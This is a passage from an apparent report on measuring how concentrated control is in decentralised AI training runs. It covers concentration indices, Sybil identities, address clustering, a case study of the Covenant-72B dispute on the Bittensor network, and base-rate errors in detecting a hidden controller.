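Even a complete and honestly written protocol is limited evidence of how a run works in practice. It describes the design at one date, and developers often describe the system they intend to build alongside the one they have. The wording can also mislead. The INTELLECT-2 paper says that its training software removes the need for "centralized orchestrators", but it also describes the central orchestrator that runs the network. Both statements are correct, because the first is about the software that links training with answer generation, and the second is about managing contributors' machines. A reader who found only one of them could conclude either that the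 network has a central orchestrator or that it has none.

Protocols also tend to cover only routine operation. INTELLECT-1's merging rules, for example, would not have specified who would decide to go back to a saved copy after the four nodes failed. An auditor should therefore ask for a record of every restart, emergency update and change of data, including the name of whoever approved it. The most useful entry would be a change that the developers wanted and the contributors refused, because if the run continued on the contributors' terms, they had real power over it.

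## Measuring how concentrated control is

Once an auditor knows who holds a run's chips, keys and servers, they may want to express how concentrated that control is as a number, for instance to compare two runs or to see whether one is becoming more centralised. Economists developed suitable formulas to study markets and incomes, and researchers have applied them to blockchains since 2017. The formulas are simple to calculate, but it is harder to decide what to count and which contributors to treat as one party.

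### Four indices

Suppose n parties contribute to a run, and s_i is the share of the computation that party i supplies. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) adds up the squares of the percentages:

$$\text{HHI}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(100\,s_i)^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of each party's percentage share of the compute. It is 10,000 if one party supplies everything and close to zero if many parties each supply a little. Squaring the shares makes large parties dominate the result. One party with 40% adds 1,600 to the index, while forty parties with 1% each add only 40 in total.

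The Gini coefficient compares every party with every other:

$$G=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

Here x_i is the amount of computation party i supplies and x̄ is the average across parties. The coefficient is 0 if all parties supply the same amount and approaches 1 if one of many parties supplies nearly everything.

Shannon entropy measures how hard it would be to guess which party performed a randomly chosen operation:

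$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\log_2 s_i$$

The result, in bits, is zero for a single party and rises as more parties share the work evenly.

The Nakamoto coefficient, the fewest parties that together hold a majority, has a simple formula if the parties are in order from largest to smallest:

$$N=\min\{k : s_1+s_2+\dots+s_k>0.5\}$$

Srinivasan and Lee's *Quantifying Decentralization* (2017) applied the Gini coefficient to Bitcoin and Ethereum and proposed the Nakamoto coefficient as an improvement. It set the Nakamoto coefficient's threshold at 51%, although any share above half is a majority. Among the studies that Ovezik et al. (2025) reviewed, the first to use entropy was Wu et al. (2019), and the first to use the HHI was Grandjean et al. (2023).

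The Gini coefficient measures inequality, not the number of parties, so it is zero when there is only one party, which has everything, as *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) points out. A lower coefficient also doesn't guarantee that more parties matter. In Srinivasan and Lee's example, a thousand exchanges with a coefficient of 0.8 might have 57 that matter, while ten miners with a coefficient of 0.7 might have only three. Despite this earlier example, *Measuring Decentralization in Bitcoin and Ethereum using Multiple Metrics and Granularities* (2021) interprets a lower coefficient as a sign that more miners would have to collude to compromise the system.

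Entropy can be high even when one party supplies most of the computation. If one party supplies 51% and 2,000 others share the rest equally, the entropy is 6.4 bits. That is higher than the 6.1 bits for seventy equal parties, each of which supplies about 1.4%.

The HHI is safer in this respect. *Statistical Confidence in Mining Power Estimates for PoW Blockchains* (2024) shows that the index exceeds 2,500 whenever one party holds a majority, so a lower figure rules out a majority. A higher figure does not prove that one exists, since three equal parties score 3,333. The 2010 US merger guidelines also classed markets above 2,500 as highly concentrated, but they were written to assess competition between firms, and there is no equivalent scale for training runs.

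The Nakamoto coefficient is the easiest to interpret, but it does not reflect how the leading parties divide their majority. It is 2 whether the two largest parties have 26% each or 49% and 2%.

### Seventy contributors

Suppose seventy contributors each supply a seventieth of the computation for a run. The HHI is 70 × (100/70)², or about 143, and it takes 36 contributors to make a majority. The auditor then discovers that one company owns thirty of them. The company's share is 42.9%, so the index becomes

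$$\left(\frac{30\times 100}{70}\right)^2+40\times\left(\frac{100}{70}\right)^2\approx 1836.7+81.6\approx 1918$$

The company now needs only six of the others for a majority, which makes the Nakamoto coefficient 7.

| Index | Seventy independent parties | One party owns thirty | One party owns all seventy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herfindahl–Hirschman index | 143 | 1,918 | 10,000 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
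| Shannon entropy | 6.1 bits | 4.0 bits | 0 bits |
| Nakamoto coefficient | 36 | 7 | 1 |

The chips and their work are the same in all three columns, and only the ownership differs. The Gini coefficient is the same for seventy independent parties as for a single owner, so it is the worst choice for measuring how concentrated control is.

Now suppose one of the forty small contributors runs the only server that merges the updates. That contributor supplies 1.4% of the computation but controls all the merging, so the Nakamoto coefficient for merging is 1, and it would stay 1 even if a thousand more contributors joined.

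The same run therefore has a coefficient of 36 for accounts that supply computation, 7 for owners who supply computation, and 1 for owners who can merge updates. All three figures are correct, so an index can be interpreted only once the auditor has specified the unit (an account, a company or a group under common control) and the layer of the system where that unit has power.

### One party under many names

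A list of contributors usually contains identities, such as cryptographic addresses, and one party can create many of them. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) proved that this is hard to prevent without a central authority. In Douceur's model, participants know each other only through messages. Two identities can directly show that they belong to different parties only by doing something together that one party could not do alone, such as solving two difficult puzzles at the same time.

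Such a test limits the number of false identities but doesn't eliminate them. A party with thirty times the resources of the weakest participant the network accepts can pass as thirty participants. If the tests happen at different times, there is no limit, because the party can use the same computer to pass each one under a different name.

Letting existing members vouch for newcomers does not stop one party from creating many identities. If five members must vouch for each newcomer, a party with enough resources for five identities can use them to admit as many more as it likes. Douceur concluded that large networks cannot in practice prevent these Sybil identities unless a trusted authority certifies each identity.

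Training is itself a test of resources, because each node needs enough hardware to deliver an update every round. If that takes one H100, a company with thirty H100s can appear as thirty contributors. All thirty would do genuine work, so checking the quality of their updates would not reveal that one company controls them. Requiring eight H100s per node would reduce the company to three identities, but it would also exclude everybody with fewer than eight.

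They could instead appoint an authority to check contributors' identities. This would make the index for computation more reliable, but the authority could decide who took part, so the Nakamoto coefficient for admission would be 1.

### Grouping identities

The alternative is to accept that some names are false and look for signs that several belong to the same owner. Ovezik and colleagues found that 14 of 20 blockchain studies had not grouped addresses by owner, which probably made the systems look more decentralised than they were. When Ovezik and colleagues labelled Bitcoin addresses with their known owners, the HHI for ownership of the currency was higher from 2016 onwards.

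For a training run, an auditor could look for four kinds of connection:

| Connection | Suspicious pattern | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | One account pays for many nodes or collects their rewards | The nodes use the same exchange or payment service |
| Timing | Nodes repeatedly join, stop and restart together | They follow the same schedule or install updates automatically |
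| Addresses | Nodes share an internet or payment address | They belong to customers of one cloud company |
| Hardware | Two identities answer with the key of one physical chip | The chip changed hands, or its owner rents it to several customers |

Most of the evidence on how well such methods work comes from cryptocurrency. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) examined free distributions of digital tokens, which people often try to claim under many addresses, known as Sybils. The researchers built a program to detect Sybils from how money moves between addresses and when they are active. It found 91.8% of the addresses that had been labelled as Sybils.

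That figure depends on the labels being right. *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (2022) describes how Hop Protocol invited the public to hunt for Sybils, and how later projects disqualified the same addresses without rechecking them. The paper warns that it is hard to be certain whether an account is a Sybil when it has neither a sequence of actions similar to other accounts nor regular transfers of money.

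Records seized from a business provide a better test of how well addresses have been grouped. *Ghost Clusters* compared the address groups of Chainalysis, the leading blockchain analysis company, with records from three illicit services that authorities had shut down. Accuracy ranged from 24.54% to 94.85%, with fewer than 0.5% false positives. The addresses Chainalysis attributed to a service almost certainly belonged to it, but the company could miss most of the service's addresses.

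Errors on this scale would have a large effect on the figures for the seventy-contributor run. If an auditor recognised only seven of the company's thirty identities, the HHI would be 229 and the Nakamoto coefficient 30. If the auditor recognised 28, the figures would be 1,686 and 9, much closer to the true values of 1,918 and 7.

False links can do even more damage. Möser and Narayanan (2021), in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, studied change in Bitcoin payments. A payer has to spend whole coins, so the software usually returns the surplus, called change, to another address the payer controls. Analysts who can identify the change in a transaction can link the two addresses.

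Möser and Narayanan tested 26 rules for identifying change returned to the sender, using 35 million Bitcoin transactions in which later activity had revealed the change. Most rules identified only 10% to 30% of it. A program that combined them identified 82%, with a false-positive rate of 0.06%. But when they applied the program to the rest of the blockchain, with an even stricter limit on false positives, it put 113 of 273 known businesses into one group. This happened because wrong links repeatedly joined everything connected to one address with everything connected to another.

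They largely solved the problem by adding evidence that addresses belonged to different owners. If one group had very likely paid another, the program kept the two apart. This left only seven wrong mergers of known businesses, or 60 when they allowed a false-positive rate of 1%.

A test for common control can wrongly group independent contributors even when there are only seventy of them. Seventy contributors form 2,415 pairs, so a test that wrongly linked 2% of pairs would produce about 48 false links, which would often be enough to chain together a third or more of the contributors. An auditor should therefore also look for evidence of independence, such as two contributors having competed for the same contract. Reporting a range would also be more honest. If the auditor can prove no links but suspects that thirty contributors are one company, the Nakamoto coefficient is "between 7 and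 36".

These error rates apply only roughly to training. Analysts can trace payments in a run that pays its contributors in cryptocurrency, but they cannot use this method to trace unpaid volunteers.

### Separate parties that act together

Parties with different owners can still work as a bloc. Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, proposed a measure for this, which they developed from a version published in *DAO Decentralization* (2023). They studied decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, whose members vote on proposals and usually have one vote per token. Their method first groups members whose interests are aligned and then measures how the tokens are spread over the groups. In its simplest form,

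$$\text{VBE}=-\log_2\left(\frac{\text{tokens in the largest bloc}}{\text{all tokens}}\right)$$

The result is 1 bit if the largest bloc has half the tokens and 0 if it has all of them. Splitting one member's tokens among a hundred accounts does not change the result, as long as the method detects the accounts' common interest and puts them in the same bloc.

Members who don't vote also form a bloc, because they share a lack of interest. Their absence gives those who do vote more power. Fábrega and colleagues describe a vote in which the holders of half the tokens don't vote and the smaller voters favour a proposal by two to one. Large holders with 12.6% of all tokens can still defeat it.

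Nobody can observe a member's interests directly, so the researchers estimated them from voting records. They tested the method on Uniswap, a DAO that holds a preliminary vote on each proposal and then a binding one. The preliminary vote is meant to build agreement, so they expected larger blocs in the binding vote. The average score fell from 0.78 to 0.66, which corresponds to the largest bloc growing from about 58% to 63% of the tokens. An index based only on who owned the tokens would have shown no change.

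The test confirms that the measure responds to agreement, but voting-bloc entropy can't distinguish persuasion from bribery or common ownership.

A more basic difficulty with training is that contributors rarely vote. Their machines run the same program and apply the same merged updates, so a method that grouped contributors by behaviour would put everyone in a healthy run into one bloc and score the run zero. Their behaviour is informative only when they could have chosen differently, such as during a disputed software update or a change of training data. Fábrega and colleagues used ten proposals at a time, but many training runs may not have ten such decisions in total.

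For decisions about code, an auditor should count the machines of contributors who install updates automatically as part of the signing-key holder's bloc, not as abstentions.

### Measuring each layer

Ovezik and colleagues developed a framework at the University of Edinburgh that divides a blockchain into eight layers. For each layer, an analyst identifies a resource, the parties that control it, and what could go wrong if too few parties controlled it.

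Their 2022 analysis of Bitcoin shows why the parties must be defined carefully. Thousands of machines did the mining, apparently for many different owners. But most owners had joined pools, whose operators decide what goes into the record, and four pools had more than 75% of the mining power. The mining layer was therefore decentralised if the parties are the owners, but centralised if they are the pool operators. In the software layer, 99.15% of full nodes ran one program, Bitcoin Core. Miners were active in 95 countries, but more than a third of the mining was in the United States.

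Ovezik and colleagues also compare a program maintained by the many employees of one organisation with a program maintained by a handful of independent developers. The first has more individual maintainers but fewer legal persons, because the organisation counts as one. A court would probably count legal persons, while someone worried about a rogue engineer would count individuals.

Srinivasan and Lee define a whole system's Nakamoto coefficient as the lowest coefficient among its essential parts. They acknowledge that the result depends on which parts one considers essential. Ethereum's coefficient is 1 if its "founder and spokesman" counts as an essential part. Bitcoin's was also 1 in 2017 if the distribution of mining by country counts, because most mining took place in China.

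To analyse the seventy-contributor run layer by layer, suppose that one company owns thirty nodes, forty other parties own one each, and every node holds a full copy of the model. One of those forty parties also runs the merging server. A new version of the code needs signatures from three of five keys, each held by a different party.

| Layer | Outcome | Fewest parties needed |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Supply more than half of it | 7 |
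| Merging | Decide how much each update counts | 1 |
| Code | Approve a new version | 3 |
| Weights | Publish the model | 1 |
| Weights | Keep the model secret | 41 |

The two results of 1 mean opposite things, because only one particular party can decide how to merge the updates, whereas any of the 41 can publish the model. An auditor therefore has to specify an outcome as well as a layer, and say whether the same few parties are always needed or any party could produce that outcome.

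### Where the comparison with mining fails

The Nakamoto coefficient uses a majority because someone with more than half of Bitcoin's mining power can reverse recent payments and spend the same coins twice. Some other blockchains are vulnerable to a party with a third of the power, and Ovezik and colleagues recommend changing the threshold for them. A training run has no standard threshold, because how much power a share of the nodes gives someone depends on the merging method.

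Suppose each of seventy nodes should report that a weight needs to move by 0.10. One node dishonestly reports 7.10. With plain averaging, the result is

$$\frac{69\times 0.10+7.10}{70}=0.20$$

With an unprotected average, a party with 1.4% of the computation has doubled the movement through a false report. If the run uses the median (the middle value) instead, that report has no effect, and a party would need 36 of the seventy nodes to set the result. The coefficient of 36 is therefore meaningful for a run that uses the median, but it overstates how many nodes a party would need to control a run that uses an unprotected average.

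Power over the weights depends even less on the share of computation if the organisers split the model among nodes, as Pluralis did. With seven stages of ten nodes each, a party needs only one node in each stage (10% of the computation) to assemble the whole model, or all ten nodes of one stage (14%) to halt the run. A company with thirty nodes might be able to do both, but it could do neither if it had five nodes in each of six stages.

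Ovezik and colleagues apply their measurement method only to resources whose units are interchangeable, such as coins or mining power. They exclude the network layer, where the pattern of connections matters. Money and computation from similar chips fit the method reasonably well. Signing keys and places in the chain of stages do not, because one key or place may confer much more power than another. For these, an auditor has to work out which combinations of parties could bring about a given outcome, as in the layered analysis, rather than add up shares.

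Even an index of computation must specify the period it covers. INTELLECT-1 had 30 providers in all but at most 14 nodes at a time. The HHI would be 333 for the whole run if all 30 providers had contributed equally, but 714 for a moment when 14 of them were equally active. Ovezik and colleagues found a similar problem with Bitcoin, whose weekly Gini coefficient changed substantially depending on whether they included miners who had produced no blocks that week.

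Leaving out small contributors can also distort measures of concentration. Many studies of token ownership consider only the largest holders, but the trend in concentration among Bitcoin's top 100 holders had a slightly negative correlation with the trend among its top 1,000. An auditor who chose the cut-off after seeing the results could make a training run seem to be becoming either more or less centralised.

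A count of participants avoids the cut-off, but it may not measure decentralisation. Ovezik and colleagues found that in Bitcoin, Litecoin and the original version of Ethereum, where miners compete with computing power, the number of block producers varied largely independently of how evenly they shared the work. They suggest economies of scale may favour large miners. Large hardware purchases are also an advantage in AI training, so a run could gain hundreds of small contributors while its largest contributor's share grew.

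A useful result for the seventy-contributor run would be that seven separately owned parties supplied more than half of the accepted computation in the last week of training, and that one party merged all of it. An official could act on this result, and another auditor could check it.

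## A disputed case: Covenant-72B and the Bittensor network

Covenant-72B is one of the largest decentralised runs so far and, like the imaginary run above, had at least seventy contributors. The startup Covenant AI developed it on the Bittensor network. In April 2026, a month after the paper on the run appeared, the company left Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of still controlling the network. Steeves denied abusing his position.

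### Open entry and selective merging

Anyone with at least eight B200s and a fairly fast internet connection could join the run without an invitation. The B200 is a data centre chip and few hobbyists own eight, although Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, describes the machines as commodity hardware.

As Lidin and colleagues describe the process, each participant held a full replica of the model, trained it for 30 steps (about 20 minutes) and uploaded a compressed update to Cloudflare, a commercial storage service. A program called a validator then chose up to 20 updates for everyone to merge. It used a scoring method called Gauntlet:

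1. The validator quickly checked every participant, for example to see whether their replica still matched the shared model.
2. For some participants, it applied the update to the model and measured how much the prediction error fell on a small sample of text.
3. It compared the improvement on text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text.
4. It combined these results with a ranking from earlier rounds and picked the highest scorers.

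Suppose an update reduces the error from 2.50 to 2.47 on the participant's assigned text, but to 2.46 on random text. The participant gets a negative score, because actually training on the assigned text should have reduced the error more on that text than on random text. They may have copied somebody else's update.

The participants downloaded the updates that the validator selected and averaged them on their own machines, so no central server merged them. But whoever ran the validator could decide whose updates were used. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and the validator selected 16.9, so about 31% of submissions had no effect on the model. Some failed the checks, and the organisers also kept slightly more participants than places so that they could quickly replace anyone who dropped out.

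The software scaled each update relative to the median size, so no participant could dominate the average by sending a very large false update. A participant could still send an update of normal size that moved the weights in a harmful direction, and only the validator's scoring could exclude it.

The project team also changed the training settings during the run. After each round, every replica moved from the old weights θ to

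$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\alpha\,\Delta$$

where Δ is the average of the chosen updates and α sets how far to follow it. After about 110,000 steps, progress had slowed and the team reduced α from 1 to 0.65. A participant who kept the old value would have ended up with different weights and probably failed the validator's check. Contributors could leave if they disliked a change, but they could hardly refuse it and stay in the run.

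The figure of seventy contributors counts identities registered on Bittensor's blockchain. Lidin and colleagues call it a lower bound because an identity can pass to a new owner. But if some were Sybil identities, meaning several controlled by one party, there could be fewer than seventy independent parties.

### Subnets, stake and emissions

Bittensor consists of "subnets", each devoted to one AI task. Participants in the subnets earn a digital currency called TAO. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counts 128 active subnets in March 2026, with up to 256 participants each. Covenant AI operated three of the subnets and trained its model on Subnet 3.

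A subnet's owner writes its rules, miners do the work, and validators score that work. The network pays all three in newly created tokens, called emissions. At the time of the dispute, miners received 41% of a subnet's emissions, validators 41% and the owner 18%.

Validators have to stake TAO (commit it to the subnet), and their scores count in proportion to their stake. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) explains that the network takes the stake-weighted median of the scores as its benchmark and trims scores that deviate from it. Suppose three validators hold 60%, 25% and 15% of the stake and give a miner scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. The benchmark is 0.2, because the first validator has more than half the stake. A party with a majority of the stake can therefore set miners' pay even if every other validator disagrees.

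Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators decided how to divide new TAO among the subnets. Since then, the division has depended mainly on how much TAO people stake in each subnet in exchange for that subnet's "alpha" tokens. Anyone who holds many of a subnet's alpha tokens can therefore reduce its income by selling them, without any special authority.

### Two signatures out of three

These payment rules are part of Bittensor's software, which a three-member body called the Triumvirate can replace. Token holders have no vote on upgrades. Bittensor's mid-2026 documentation, *Governance*, describes the Triumvirate members' keys as belonging to the Opentensor Foundation, which has run the network since its early days.

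Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* adds that any two of the three keys are enough to approve an upgrade. The keyholders are employees of the foundation, which has not published their names. A separate organisation, the Rao Foundation, develops the core software and operates all the machines that add entries to the ledger. Steeves was chief executive of the Opentensor Foundation until February 2026 and is now a core developer at the Rao Foundation.

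The network once had another check on upgrades. Under rules that Bittensor documented in 2025, more than half of a "Senate" had to approve a proposal, and a member of the Triumvirate had to act on it. By mid-2026 the developers had removed the Senate from the software. Blockworks still lists Senate members in one part of its filing but says in another that no Senate exists, so an auditor would need to check the software itself.

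Upgrades require signatures from two of the three keyholders, so the Nakamoto coefficient for upgrades is 2 when counting individuals. It is 1 when counting legal entities, because all three keyholders work for the same foundation. If Dare's allegation is true, it is also 1 when counting individuals. Power over upgrades was therefore concentrated in either case, and the dispute was about whether one man held it alone.

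### The accusations and the reply

Dare published a statement on 9 April 2026. As The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported, he alleged that Steeves "maintains effective control over the triumvirate" and introduced changes whenever he liked. He also accused Steeves of four actions against Covenant AI:

- suspending emissions to its subnets
- removing its power to moderate its own discussion channels
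- declaring its infrastructure obsolete without consultation
- selling large amounts of tokens during disagreements to put pressure on the company.

Steeves answered the next day. According to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he wrote, "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions." He said he had sold some of his alpha tokens because Covenant AI's subnets were not running and were burning (destroying) nearly all their rewards. He added that the sales had affected emissions just as anyone else's would, and that they amounted to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams.

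Steeves acknowledged that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts that Steeves called honest criticism, but he denied removing Dare as moderator. He said he did not know what the complaint about infrastructure meant. He did not address the allegation that he controlled the Triumvirate.

Both men had financial interests in the outcome. TAO Daily, which covers Bittensor for its community, reports in *The Bittensor Schism* that Dare sold subnet tokens for about 37,000 TAO (roughly $10 million) within hours of his announcement. Many users accused him of abandoning his investors. TAO's price fell from $338 to $285 in two hours, which would also have reduced the value of anything Steeves still held. Dare's sale is a reason to question his motives, but it isn't evidence about who controlled the keys.

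Steeves and Dare had also worked together closely. Steeves is a co-author of the paper that introduced Gauntlet, along with Dare and four others from the Covenant-72B team. The owner of another subnet claimed that Steeves had built the first version of Subnet 3 and given Dare its owner key for free. The joint paper is consistent with that claim but doesn't prove it.

### What public records could settle

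Bittensor's ledger records stakes, rewards and software upgrades. It could help test some of these claims, but others concern private conversations or events outside the network.

| Claim | What the ledger could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Steeves suspended emissions | When payments fell, and whether a sale or an upgrade came first | Whether he had told the keyholders to approve an upgrade |
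| The subnets were burning their rewards | How much they paid out and how much they destroyed | Why their owner chose this |
| Steeves sold tokens as a threat | The date and size of sales from wallets known to be his | His purpose, or sales from wallets nobody has linked to him |
| Steeves controls the Triumvirate | Which keys signed each upgrade, in what order and how quickly | Who held the keys and how freely they decided |
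| Steeves restricted Dare's moderation | Nothing | Who changed the settings, which only the chat service's logs could show |
| Dare sold out before investors could react | The time and size of the transfers | Whether the sale or the principle came first in his mind |

The first claim is the easiest to investigate. Dare's account would be supported if emissions stopped just after an upgrade that singled out Covenant AI's subnets, and Steeves's if they declined after his sales in line with the ordinary formula. In the second case, Dare could still be right that one large holder had cut his company's income, but wrong to call it a suspension.

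One statistic drawn from the ledger is already disputed. On the day of Dare's announcement, a new website called Tao Papers published what it described as evidence from several whistleblowers. According to Unchained, the site claims that 38 of 41 network upgrades between 2023 and 2026 came from infrastructure that Steeves controlled, and that the other keyholders signed within minutes.

Anyone could check the number of upgrades and the timing of the signatures, but it is harder to establish that particular machines or keys belonged to Steeves. The keyholders might have signed quickly because they approved whatever he sent them, or because they had already agreed on the change in private. A refused upgrade would be better evidence of their independence, but a private refusal would not appear on the ledger.

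### After Covenant AI left

In June 2026 Steeves published an essay that partly confirms Dare's description of the network. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Roadmap to a 1,000-Year Intelligence Federation* summarises the essay, referring to Steeves by his online name, Const. He acknowledged that Bittensor was not yet decentralised in the way Bitcoin is, and that he and a small group of trusted engineers decided its direction.

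Steeves defended this as a temporary necessity. He argued that AI changes too quickly for democratic decisions and that decentralising too early would make a mediocre design permanent. He pointed out that Bitcoin's creator had controlled it for its first two and a half years, and he set a target of about eighteen months for giving up his own control. He also listed ways Bittensor was already decentralised, such as open entry and 128 separate subnet teams. The essay is strong evidence that he led the network's development in June, but it does not show that he suspended Covenant AI's emissions in April or that the keyholders obeyed him.

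The network has since changed how people gain control of subnets. Steeves responded to Covenant AI's departure by promoting Conviction, a mechanism that bases ownership of a subnet on how many of its tokens someone has locked up. Bittensor's *Releases* lists it among the upgrades of July 2026. In August, the developers set the threshold for a takeover at 18% and revised the calculation to make takeovers more expensive, after an earlier upgrade had made them cheaper. Since October, subnet owners have been able to choose their own share of emissions, from 0% to 33%.

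Conviction could make it harder for an owner to sell out suddenly, as Dare did, but it also gives large token holders a new way to gain control of a subnet. Because these changes were software upgrades, they depended on the Triumvirate's keys.

Reform of the Triumvirate itself has been slower. In May, Steeves presented a plan to introduce governance on the blockchain during the summer, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), updated in August, describes a two-stage system that was not yet in operation, and the list of upgrades through October has no entry for it.

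Under the plan, a selected group of up to 20 people could propose changes, and two of the three Triumvirate members would have to approve each one. Up to 32 reviewers, all subnet owners or large validators, would then have a day or two to object. A change would fail if at least 51% of them voted against it, which means 17 votes if 32 different people filled the seats. Otherwise it would take effect. The Triumvirate could no longer impose a change that most reviewers opposed, but any two of its members could still block a change that all 32 wanted. The review would provide no check until people filled the reviewers' seats.

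### Each layer separately

The best published figures on the concentration of stake come from Lui and Sun, who work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI. They collected daily records for 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets that were active between March 2023 and February 2025. For each subnet, they calculated how evenly its wallets shared the stake and the rewards:

| Measure | Stake | Rewards |
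|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 1% of wallets, median subnet | 90% | 24% |
| Gini coefficient, average | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Herfindahl–Hirschman index, average | 1,377 | 623 |

The average index for stake was about what it would be if seven holders had equal shares. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of the wallets held a majority of the stake. Concentration was lower in older subnets and in those with more wallets.

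The 90% figure may exaggerate inequality among those with real influence, because Lui and Sun counted miners as well as validators, and miners can take part with little stake. Among validators alone, the top 1% held 65% of the stake on average. But if one owner held several of the largest wallets, the true concentration would be higher.

Lui and Sun also found that miners' rewards correlated much more strongly with their stake (0.50 to 0.80) than with their performance scores (0.10 to 0.30). They conclude that the system mainly rewards wealth. Higher rewards could also partly explain the larger stakes, because miners who earn more have more tokens to stake.

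These figures predate both Covenant-72B and the current way of dividing emissions among subnets, so they can't show who had most influence over Subnet 3 during the run. With that limitation, the layers compare as follows:

| Layer | Who had the power | Fewest parties needed to control it |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Participants with at least eight B200s each | 9 for most of an average round, if all were independent and contributed equally |
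| Choice of updates | Operator of the validator | 1, in the process the paper describes |
| Merging | Every participant, using the same formula | Nobody could change the shared result alone, except through the code or the choice of updates |
| Validator stake | Largest holders | Under 1% of wallets in most subnets, 2023–2025 |
| Funding | People who staked TAO in the subnet | Unknown for Subnet 3 |
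| Protocol upgrades | Triumvirate | 2 keyholders, or 1 if Dare is right |

Control of the network was also different from control of the model. Covenant AI had finished the training before the dispute became public, and it released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use them, so Steeves could not have taken the model back even if he could have stopped every payment to the company. The four actions Dare complained about concerned money, infrastructure and discussion channels, not interference with the training. During the run, Covenant AI's team had more direct power than Steeves over what the model learned, because it chose the data and settings.

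Many separate contributors can therefore supply the computation for a run while a few people control its funding or its network's rules. How often this happens is unknown. Covenant-72B drew unusual scrutiny because its developer and the network's co-founder fell out in public. Another network with the same division of power might operate for years without anyone having a reason to examine it.

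## Combining the evidence and counting the errors

Without a public dispute like the one over Covenant-72B, a regulator looking for a hidden controller would have to compare many sites, most of them unrelated. Even an accurate test would then produce far more false links than true ones.

### What a positive result is worth

Take a group of sites in which one pair in 1,000 is linked, meaning that both sites work on the same training run for the same controller. A test flags 98% of linked pairs and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged pair really is linked is

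$$\frac{0.001\times 0.98}{0.001\times 0.98+0.999\times 0.01}\approx 0.089$$

or about 9%. The positive result has made a link about 90 times more probable, but most flagged pairs are still innocent because there were so many innocent pairs to begin with.

It is easier to add further signals if the probability is written as odds. The odds of a link start at 1 to 999. Each independent signal multiplies them by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the signal is for linked pairs than for unlinked ones. The test has a ratio of 0.98/0.01, or 98. A second signal that is 20 times likelier under common control gives

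$$\frac{1}{999}\times 98\times 20\approx 1.96$$

Odds of 1.96 to 1 are a probability of about 66%. With 1,000 sites there are 499,500 pairs, and if the second signal appears in 80% of linked pairs and 4% of unlinked ones, the numbers are:

| Stage | Linked pairs | Unlinked pairs | Chance that a pair is linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 500 | 499,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the test | 490 | 4,990 | 9% |
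| Flagged, and showing the second signal | 392 | 200 | 66% |

One run spread over 32 sites could account for the 500 linked pairs. The other 968 sites are honest, but each belongs to 999 pairs, so it would appear in about ten false links on average. A program that treated every flagged pair as connected would probably put nearly all the sites in one group, much as Möser and Narayanan's program did with Bitcoin businesses. The second signal removes most of the false links but also loses a fifth of the true links the test had found.

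Stefan Axelsson described this problem in 2000 for software that detects intruders in computer networks. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that the field still lacks a clear understanding of how low a false-alarm rate has to be. In the example above, the rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1% for even half the flagged pairs to be actually linked.

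The answer also depends on the starting figure of one linked pair in 1,000, and nobody knows the real figure. A positive test would mean a 50% chance of a link if one pair in 100 were linked, but only a 0.1% chance if one in 100,000 were. Investigators can improve their starting odds by comparing fewer sites. If a tip led them to 50 sites that had bought chips through the same distributor, they would have only 1,225 pairs to test and would get about 12 false links.

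### Error rates of the methods so far

The 98% and 1% in the example are assumptions. Researchers have measured error rates for several narrower questions:

| Method | Question | Share missed | False-alarm rate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip readings (Rahman and Tajdari) | Is this chip training a model? | About 1% | 3.06% | Real runs, many of them disguised |
| Power meter for a building (Kimpson and colleagues) | Is this site training a model? | Up to 4% | 1% | Simulation without disguises |
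| Adding up a customer's jobs (Seferis and Fist) | Do these jobs form one run? | Not measured | Not measured | Proposed procedure |
| Commercial address groups (*Ghost Clusters*) | Do these addresses belong to one service? | 5% to 75% | Under 0.5% | Records of three seized services |
| Combined rules for Bitcoin (Möser and Narayanan) | Which address received the payer's change? | 18% | 0.06% | Past transactions |

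None of these studies tested whether two training sites had the same controller, which is the most important question here, so they give no error rate for it. The figures can also go out of date. Möser and Narayanan found that the usefulness of individual rules changed over the years, and training software changes much faster than Bitcoin does.

Errors build up when one method relies on another, as Seferis and Fist's procedure relies on a program like Rahman and Tajdari's. If the program recognises training at each site 99% of the time, and its errors at different sites are independent, it will recognise all 32 sites of a run only 72% of the time. Investigators would still find most of the run, but they might underestimate its size and conclude that it was below a legal threshold.

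A negative result can be misleading too. If the test catches 98% of linked pairs, a negative result divides the odds of a link by about 50. But the controllers with the most to hide will probably be the ones who study the test, and if they can disguise their traffic so that the test catches only half of their linked pairs, a negative result only halves the odds.

### Signals with a common cause

Multiplying the odds by 20 is correct only if the two signals are independent. Among unlinked pairs, the ones the test flags must be no more likely than the others to show the second signal.

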